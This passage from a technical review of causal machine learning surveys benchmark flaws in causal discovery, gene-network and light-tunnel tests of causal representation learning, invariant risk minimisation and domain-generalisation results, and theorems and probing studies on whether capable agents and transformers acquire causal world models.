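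Rescaling does not fully repair the benchmarks. In simulated chains with independently drawn effects, the correlation between neighbours also tends to grow in the causal direction, and Reisach and colleagues used this to orient rescaled chains better than chance. The finding does not affect PC, whose independence tests do not depend on units, or later versions of LiNGAM. But it means that several years of reported progress came partly from a regularity introduced by the researchers' own simulators.

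### Gene networks

Genes allow a harder test, because biologists can now reduce the activity of hundreds of them, one at a time, and measure how individual cells respond. In *CausalBench*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) assembled two such experiments, one with 622 perturbed genes and one with 383, each covering about 160,000 cells. Nobody knows the true network, so they held back a fifth of the data to check the predicted arrows. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, they measured how far B's activity shifted when A was perturbed. They also estimated how many real effects each method had missed, and compared the predicted networks with databases of known interactions.

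Methods that used the perturbations did no better than methods that used only unperturbed cells, contrary to theory and to the results on simulated data. Sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues had built as a diagnostic, ranked first on one cell line and third on the other.

A public competition in 2023 then produced much better methods. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods did use the perturbations and topped the ranking. One of the two best, Mean Difference, ranks pairs of genes by how much the average activity of one changes when the other is perturbed. This is barely causal discovery in the sense of PC or NOTEARS, because it does not separate direct effects from indirect ones. If A acts on B and B acts on C, perturbing A changes C, and Mean Difference may report an arrow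 from A to C even though A does not act on C directly. The benchmark's main score cannot make the distinction either, so it counts such an arrow as a success. A list of large effects is useful for choosing drug targets, but it does not show what would happen to C if A were perturbed while B was held fixed.

The competition's winner, described in *PSGRN* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is similar. It uses correlations between genes as provisional labels and trains a classifier on them, which then ranks all the pairs. On the larger network, 96% of its top 5,000 pairs showed a significant effect in the held-out cells. The interaction databases listed 67% of the pairs, but these made up only 6% of all the known interactions. Both figures are rough because the databases are incomplete and not specific to one type of cell.

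*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, November 2026) helps explain the gap between simulation and reality. On simulated networks of ten genes with clean measurements, two causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.80 for Mean Difference, so their extra structure does help under favorable conditions. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference scored higher. On real melanoma cells it again tended to score highest, and the methods barely agreed with one another. Among the methods that could handle all 221 perturbed genes, no two produced networks that shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one of those networks can be nearly right.

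Other recent work is more encouraging, though harder to check. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) estimated a network of 788 genes from perturbation data. Genes central to the network tended to differ from others in how essential they are to the cell, as measured in separate data. This suggests that the network captures something real, but it doesn't confirm any particular causal link.

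Experimenters can verify the causal graph of a physical device, unlike that of a cell. *CDFM* (2026) presents a network pretrained on simulated causal systems, like the effect estimators Do-PFN and CausalPFN, but it returns a graph. It did well on measurements from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled optical device, and on 95 real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. PC could not orient any of these pairs, because the two possible directions between linked variables are Markov equivalent. CDFM must therefore rely on asymmetries like those LiNGAM uses, which it learned from its training simulations. Applying it to a new domain assumes that the simulated asymmetries also hold there.

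### When the variables are unknown

Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables themselves. The usual set-up assumes that a mixing function g turns causal factors z, such as the position and colour of an object, into an observation x = g(z), such as an image. A trained encoder should recover the factors from x, possibly in a different order or in different units.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that observations alone cannot guarantee this, even when the factors are independent. Two independent factors with standard normal distributions show why. Define

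z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are also independent and standard normal. An encoder that returns z₁′ and z₂′ accounts for every image exactly as well as one that returns the true factors, but each of its outputs mixes both factors. Non-normal factors do not help here, although they did for LiNGAM, because one can stretch each factor until its distribution is normal, rotate the pair as above and undo the stretching. A sufficiently flexible g will compensate for all three steps.

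Data from experiments can rule out the mixed solution. Suppose an experimenter raises the average of z₁ by 1. In the true description one factor shifts, while in the rotated one both shift by 0.71. If the encoder must represent each environment as a change to a single factor, the rotated description no longer fits. Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in 2023. It requires one environment for each intervened factor and linear effects between the factors with Gaussian noise, but it allows the mixing function to be curved.

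Dingling Yao and colleagues instead use several views, meaning instruments that respond to overlapping sets of factors. Their method can recover the factors two views share as a block, but not necessarily each factor separately. In a third approach, CITRIS, Phillip Lippe and colleagues use data collected over time. They assume that factors at one moment affect only later moments, and that there is a record of which factor was intervened on at each step.

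### An optical test with known causes

Researchers had mostly tested causal representation learning methods on synthetic data that matched the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel instead. A lamp at one end has red, green and blue settings. Its light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera, and sensors along the way record light intensity, electric current and the filter angles. The three colour settings and two filter angles are the true causal factors.

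The physics is simple. The share of light that gets through the filters varies with the squared cosine of the angle between them, plus a small amount that leaks through. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could read all five factors from the images. Because the experimenters set the factors, they could draw them from whatever causal model each method assumed, so the only departure from the theory was the real device.

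They also built a noiseless simulator of the tunnel and ran each method on both versions, five times with different random starting points. The table shows the average results for two of the methods.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz's method: correlation with true factors | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Buchholz's method: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
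| CITRIS: match between each output and its own factor | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong factor | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Buchholz's method worked fairly well on the simulator but failed on the tunnel, where its five runs produced very different graphs. The tunnel differs from the simulator mainly in its noise. Its lamp flickers about 2,000 times a second and its sensors add errors, whereas the method's implementation assumes that the same factors always produce the same image. CITRIS failed in both settings, so noise cannot be the main explanation for its failure.

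Yao's multiview method succeeded only in recovering the lamp's colours, which it did from the images and light sensors together. It could not recover the filter angles from the images, even when the second view was a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly. An encoder with the same architecture could recover the angles from the images when trained with the correct answers, so the images did contain the information. Results on the simulator were no better. Two of the three methods failed on data simpler than many of the rendered scenes commonly used as benchmarks.

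### The defence, and the trouble with the scores

Defenders of the field can point out that none of this contradicts a theorem. The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and their guarantees do not apply when an assumption fails. Gamella and colleagues largely agree. They consider the theory quite advanced and argue that researchers have neglected the engineering needed to make implementations run reliably outside the laboratories where they were written.

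One can also question how fairly Gamella and colleagues ran the methods. CITRIS's developers chose among trained models with an extra measure that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues left it out because no real user would have those factors, which is reasonable in a test of practical use, but CITRIS therefore ran without part of its original procedure. They did use the original code where they could, reproduce the methods' published synthetic experiments, search widely over settings and get help from Buchholz and Yao. They concede that a different architecture or more data might have made CITRIS or the multiview method work. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they corrected the paper, mainly to clarify that different settings of the tunnel always give different images, which many of the theorems require. The correction did not change the reported failures.

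CDFM's later success on light-tunnel data does not answer them, because CDFM received the measured variables and only had to find the arrows between them. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers a compromise for testing, with realistic simulated scenes, still and moving, whose causal factors are known exactly. Simulation makes failures easier to diagnose, but it would have exposed a method's sensitivity to a flickering lamp only if someone had thought to simulate the flicker.

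Even a good score may mean little. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial encoders whose quality they knew in advance and checked whether the standard scores agreed. Every score misled in at least one common setting. The most familiar, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true factor with one output and averages the correlations. It has three serious weaknesses:

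- When the true factors are strongly correlated, an encoder that mixes them all can score up to 0.97.
- An encoder that returns one factor correctly and drops all the others scores 1, because the score counts only matched pairs.
- With half as many outputs as samples, an encoder that returned random numbers scored 0.83, because among many random outputs some will match a factor by luck.

Another common score, R², measures how well the true factors can be predicted from all the outputs together. Random encoders earned no credit on it, but it cannot distinguish separate factors from an invertible mixture of them. It can also penalise an encoder for omitting a redundant factor. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so an encoder that returns current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. Its R² may still be lower, because the model that predicts the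 factors can fail to learn the product.

These weaknesses affect the two results of the optical test differently. The tunnel's factors were correlated by design, which can raise the mean correlation, so flaws in the score are unlikely to explain the low 0.29 on real data. They may have inflated the 0.89 on the simulator, though the nearly correct graph suggests that most of that score reflects real recovery of the factors. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random encoder's score on the same data. Their warning also applies to large language models, where an analyst may compare thousands of activations using only a few hundred labelled examples.

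## Invariant prediction under changed conditions

One reason to look for causes is to make predictions that stay accurate when conditions change. If a new hospital, country or season changes some of the equations in a causal model but not the one for the outcome, the relation between the outcome and its direct causes should stay the same. A predictor that uses only those causes should then keep working.

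Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with three equations, which one can read as describing a river. Rainfall X₁ affects the river's height Y, which affects a gauge reading X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best straight-line prediction of Y from both measurements is

X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1)

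The weight on the gauge depends on the environment: it is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. A prediction from rainfall alone gives rainfall a weight of 1 whatever the value of σ². On ordinary days with σ² at 10, using the gauge cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91. But if the gauge jams at a reading of one million, a prediction that uses it will be wrong by about 900,000, while the rainfall prediction will not change. The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the other variables, however extreme. A related theorem shows, roughly, that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

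The argument does not cover every kind of change. A dam would alter the equation for the river's height. Similarly, US states set their own eligibility rules for food stamps, so a model that predicts who receives them may fail in a new state even if it uses only causes. Unmeasured causes are also a problem. If snowmelt raises the river too, and accompanies rain in some regions but not in others, the relation between rain and height will differ by region. A stable relation also doesn't help with predictions outside the observed range. Heavy enough rain makes a river overflow its banks, which a line fitted to ordinary days does not predict.

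### Searching for stable sets of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed the idea by using stability to find causes. Their method needs data from at least two environments, but the analyst does not have to know which variables differ between them. The faster of their two versions works as follows.

1. List every subset of the possible predictors, including the empty set.
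2. For each subset, fit one regression to all the data and test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject the subset if they do not.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

Suppose the river's own noise stays constant, and the data come from a dry season and a wet season in which someone has also reset the gauge. With enough data, only the subset {rainfall} survives, so the method reports rainfall. If only the gauge had changed, the river's height would have the same distribution in both environments. The empty set would then survive as well, and the method would report nothing.

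If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the full set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, any variables shared by all the passing sets must be direct causes. The method therefore reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, without the faithfulness assumption that the PC algorithm relies on. However, it requires the outcome's equation, including its noise, to be the same in every environment. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the noise in Y varies, so the method could reject even the correct set. The search also requires much more computation as predictors are added, since 30 predictors have over a billion subsets.

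### Invariant risk minimisation

Images present a different difficulty, because no single pixel causes an object to be a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can do well by recognising the landscape, but then fail on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the landscape is unreliable, but researchers normally shuffle the photographs together and lose this information.

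Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ, a set of features computed from the image, and a classifier w that uses them. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)  subject to  w minimising Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

In other words, a single classifier must be the best possible one for those features in all the environments at once. This is hard to optimise directly, so the practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and minimises

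Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. λ determines how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. The label was 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random for a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

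A classifier's score represents the logarithm of the odds, so a cue that is right 80% of the time should get a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and one that is right 90% of the time should get 2.20. Ordinary training on the combined data gives colour a score of 1.73, which is too high for one environment and too low for the other, so neither derivative is zero. The digit's shape should get 1.10 in both environments and incurs no penalty. But colour has the lower loss, 0.42 against 0.56 per environment, and its squared derivative is only 0.0075. Relying on shape alone therefore gives a lower penalised loss than relying on colour alone only if λ is above about 19.

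| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost almost 17 points of training accuracy and gained 50 at test. The results on grey images show how much of this gain was possible if one already knew that colour was the problem. IRM had to infer that from the difference between the two training environments, where colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time. Its success also depended on the example. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable cue and shape the unstable one, and the practical version of IRM failed.

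### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the IRM objective has the right solution. In their model, the label comes with invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label changes. When the observations are a linear function of these features, the best invariant predictor minimises the IRM objective only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

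For example, suppose two equally noisy environmental features have averages of 2 and 1 for positive examples in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so a classifier that uses the sum passes the test for invariance and has a lower loss than one that ignores it. In a new environment with averages of −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. In a third training environment with averages of 1 and 1, the sum would have averaged 2, and the classifier would have failed the test. By this count, two environments are enough for the coloured digits, which have one environmental feature. Ordinary photographs may have thousands of environmental features, but PACS, a common benchmark, has only four environments.

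For non-linear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. It appears almost perfectly invariant during training, but in an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier. If the environmental relations reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. The construction proves that the objective cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not prove that gradient descent would find it.

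### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, then ran a much broader test. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they compared nine training methods on DomainBed, a new test suite with seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs and cartoons. They trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's environments, and tested each on the environment left out.

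Their main concern was how researchers choose settings such as λ without having data from the new environment in advance. The table gives average test accuracy for three ways of choosing.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, digits | IRM, digits | Ordinary, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
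| One training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test environment itself | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM's large advantage on coloured digits appears only when the experimenter chooses settings using test data. Choosing them with images from the training environments favours settings that let the network use colour, because colour predicts the label there. Across all seven datasets, none of the other eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also outperformed the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned it carefully. They argue that a method is incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, not that invariance is useless.

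*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) later questioned DomainBed's test because it uses networks already trained on other labelled images. That training may have given the networks information about the supposedly unseen environment.

### Sixteen tasks with real populations

It is hard to say which features of an image are causes. For tables of data about people, researchers can consult medical and social research to judge which features are causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task was naturally divided into domains, such as US states, and they tested on domains they had excluded from training.

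They grouped the features by their causal relation to the outcome. Of the 25 features for diabetes, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal, judging that these almost certainly affect diabetes and that the reverse is hard to argue. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity and diet, that may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were classed as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them. For each group, they trained many kinds of model, from tree ensembles to neural networks, and chose settings using only data from the training domains.

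In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features likewise beat those with the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone. When moved to a new domain, they lost significantly more accuracy than models with all the features in seven tasks. They clearly lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common answer.

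By themselves, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of five tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Most surprisingly, adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. IRM and four related methods never beat a standard model using the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

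*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reuses the feature groups on some of the same tasks and shows the size of the effect more clearly. These are average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble.

| Features | Training domains | New domains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Causal and arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
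| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Most of the gap comes from the narrow definition of a cause. The theory requires all the direct causes, and Nastl and Hardt accept that their strict selection probably leaves some out. Using all the features gains only 0.3 points over using the wider group, and three of the four other methods that Reddy and colleagues tried did slightly better in new domains with the wider group alone. The evidence that non-causal features help is therefore weaker than the headline result suggests, but there is still no sign of the advantage that causal features were supposed to have.

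Nastl and Hardt moved single features between groups and tested 500 random subsets per task to check whether a sorting mistake could explain their results. The exception was a task about predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, in which models did better in new domains without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That feature is plainly a cause of the outcome, so the exception does not favour causal selection either.

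*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a network that predicts intensive care patients' outcomes from direct causes only, and proves that this choice gives the best worst-case performance. In the paper's tests, however, a version that used all the variables generalised even better.

### Why the extra features help

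One possible explanation is that the differences between US states are too mild for causal features to predict best. In the river example with σ² at 10, suppose the gauge slips instead of jamming, so that every reading is too high by the same amount. The prediction that uses both measurements stays more accurate than the one from rainfall alone until the slip exceeds √11, or about 3.3 times the gauge's usual error. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations, where causal features were best only after a strong shift. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the predictor that works best with all the features in one domain also works best in the other.

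Nastl and Hardt also doubt that causal relations are as universal as the theory assumes. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In their simulation, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a regression on the combined data shows it falling, as in the kidney-stone table. IRM produces the same error. Adding a feature that the confounder affects brings the predictions closer to the truth, even though this feature does not influence the outcome. In the food-stamp data, a household feature might carry information about a state's economic policy. On this account, a model should learn what is specific to each environment instead of discarding it.

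The simulation is convincing, but the general case is less secure. The slides for *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, which Reddy and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, repeat a theorem that relies on two inequalities. Both can hold only in the special case where knowing the environment leaves the features exactly as informative about the outcome as before. The measurements on real data also look wrong. For seven of eight data sets, Reddy and colleagues estimate that the environment adds about 2 units of information about the outcome beyond what the features give, but the outcomes are yes-or-no, so the figure cannot exceed 1 bit.

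Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute more of the failure to the methods. With few training environments, nobody can verify that a feature is invariant, and a penalty may make the network discard useful information about the real causes as well. They note that combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights during training, has substantially outperformed ordinary training on the image benchmarks. They think this works because the combined model keeps more of the information about the real causes.

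### Average and worst-case accuracy

Defenders of invariance object that most of these benchmarks could not have shown its benefit, because a method designed to ignore misleading cues has little to offer when the cues do not mislead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that of their seven image sets, only the coloured digits change the relation between image and label. In the others the pictures change, but a picture of a dog is still labelled as a dog.

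How methods rank also depends on whether they are scored by average or worst-case accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues, though critical of IRM, stress that it aims to reduce the worst-case error, and that ordinary training already handles the average. Suppose a classifier will face ten environments, and colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in nine of them and 10% of the time in the last. Relying on colour gives an average accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 75% for relying on shape. In the worst environment, colour gives 10% and shape gives 75%. A hospital might reasonably prefer the classifier that relies on shape, despite its lower average accuracy.

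*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows how much performance depends on the training environments. On coloured digits, standard methods did well where colour kept its usual relation to the label and badly where the relation reversed. Adding a training environment with the reversed relation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy, while adding another with the usual relation helped little. Ordinary training may therefore be enough if the training data already include a reversal.

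These objections explain why invariant methods might not outperform other methods on existing benchmarks, but they are not evidence that invariant methods work. Nastl and Hardt reply that advocates of causal methods need to produce real data sets on which those methods win. They suggest trying to predict deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would rate people with asthma as low-risk at home, where they don't get that treatment.

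## Whether capable models acquire causal knowledge unaided

A model trained on medical textbooks as well as hospital records might avoid rating pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk if treated at home. The methods so far rely on an analyst to supply causal assumptions, but by Sutton's argument, broad enough training might produce causal knowledge without that help. Several theorems now show what an agent must have learned if it copes well with enough different situations. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual networks have learned it.

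### What coping with change requires

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff, called its utility. The payoff depends on the decision and on the environment, which is described by a causal graph and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of these variables or none. A policy is a rule that turns its observations into a decision.

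Their two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the environment, just as labelling a photograph does not change what is in it, and that no single policy is best in every possible environment. If one were, the agent would not need to know anything about its own environment.

The environment then changes through local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant or turning yes into no. Interventions can also be mixed, such as a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of another. The agent is told the mixture and must choose a policy without further training. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that mixture.

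Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all such tasks. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. The proof gives a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions and the utility function.

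### Finding an arrow from an agent's decisions

Suppose an agent must decide whether to close a riverside road without seeing the weather or the river. Closing the road scores 3 points more than leaving it open if the river floods, and 1 point less if it does not. Let p be the probability of a flood when someone makes it rain. The expected advantage of closing the road is then 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

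To find p, we mix this intervention with another. With probability q someone makes it rain, and otherwise someone holds the river down so that it cannot flood. The advantage of closing the road becomes

q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

The best decision therefore switches from open to closed at q = 1/(4p). If the agent switches at q = 1/3, then p is 0.75.

Next, someone prevents rain with probability q and otherwise floods the river deliberately. If p₀ is the probability of a flood without rain, the switch comes at q = 3/(4(1 − p₀)), so a switch at 5/6 means p₀ is 0.1. Making it rain instead of preventing rain raises the chance of a flood from 10% to 75%, so there is a causal path from rain to the river. If we had intervened on a river gauge instead, both calculations would have given the same chance of a flood, even if the gauge normally tracks the river closely.

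According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone are almost never enough to determine the effects of an intervention. The agent's decisions provide the missing information here, because the best decision under an intervention depends on what the intervention does.

Real agents make mistakes, and one whose regret can be as high as 0.1 points may switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.83. Halving the maximum regret narrows the range for p to between 0.71 and 0.79. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The recovered graph can lack arrows for effects weaker than this error. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

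The theorem's main limitation is that it requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable. An agent that handles fewer changes may need only part of the causal model. This fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using all the features did well in new US states, where the changes may have been mild. The theorem also assumes that decisions do not affect the environment, which excludes most robots, although in 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to decisions that do.

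The theorem assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that has to detect the change itself, as it may in real life, needs at least as much knowledge.

The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent. When observations do not settle a causal question, broad training can provide the answer only if the data contain it in some other form or the learner's built-in assumptions supply it.

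### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. For each state and action, the probability of each next state is fixed, and a world model is an estimate of these probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

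An agent's choices between goals can reveal probabilities. Suppose, for example, that pulling a lever opens a door with probability P. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times in n pulls, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. As k increases, its choice switches near k = nP, so dividing the k at which it switches by n gives an estimate of P.

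In general, one can recover an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.053 when n is 201. Agents that manage longer sequences must therefore have more accurate world models. Those models can still be very inaccurate about rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than a very small probability.

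The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tried the recovery method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. It is unclear what the result implies for agents that see only part of their environment, as most agents outside simulations do.

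A world model in this sense contains less than a causal model. If two variables change together at each step, the transition probabilities specify how likely each pair of values is, but not which variable affects the other. An agent can plan for new goals without knowing this, but it needs to know it if someone may intervene on one of the variables.

### What an agent must remember

In both theorems, the agent receives a description of the altered environment or works in one that never changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. The paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same visible state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state, because otherwise it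 would act the same way in both.

One test used a simple maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the up and down controls are swapped, which the agent can discover only by trying them. Choosing at random at the fork would succeed half the time. A trained agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time.

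Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal activations whether the controls were swapped. It did no better than chance when the agents first reached the fork. After the agents had tried one direction and come back, its accuracy was 97% to 100% for agents with memory and 50% for the agent without memory.

Their second theorem shows that one can reconstruct the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory is sufficient to predict the value of special goals that test what will happen at the next step. Assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion. Good performance by itself only requires the memory to distinguish between environments.

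These theorems show what an agent must have learned if it is competent in a precisely defined sense, but no one has shown that any existing language model or robot meets the definition. They also show that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers therefore have to test a trained network to find out what it has learned.

### Othello boards

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. According to Richens and Everitt's summary, the network had learned to represent the state of the board in its activations, and Neel Nanda later showed that the representation was linear. When researchers changed the activations to represent a different board state, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board states unlike those in training. This is good evidence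 that predicting moves can lead a network to represent what determines them, and to use that representation.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. After this training, each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Different move orders can lead to the same board, so a network that relied on the board would predict the same label for each of those orders.

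The transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike. Without Othello training, it scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62 with the training and 0.84 without. With Othello training, the other four kinds of network improved on the first measure and got worse on the second. All of them tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves, and the original task had required them to get only those moves right.

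These results are compatible with Li's, because a network can use the board state to predict moves without using it to learn a new task from 100 examples. But they show that finding a representation inside a network is not enough to conclude that the network will apply it elsewhere.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test in physics. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, while Newton's law of gravitation also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, even for systems it had not seen.

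They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that described the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance between them. For five samples of systems, the search returned five different formulas. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

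The orbits may not have contained all the necessary information, but this does not fully explain the failure. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, while the force on it is proportional to its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. A network they trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to recover the law.

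The theorems help to explain this failure. Predicting undisturbed orbits is one task in one kind of environment, and geometric patterns are enough for it. Training never required the network to work out, for example, what would happen if someone doubled the sun's mass. The failure shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a general physical law, though broader training might still produce one.

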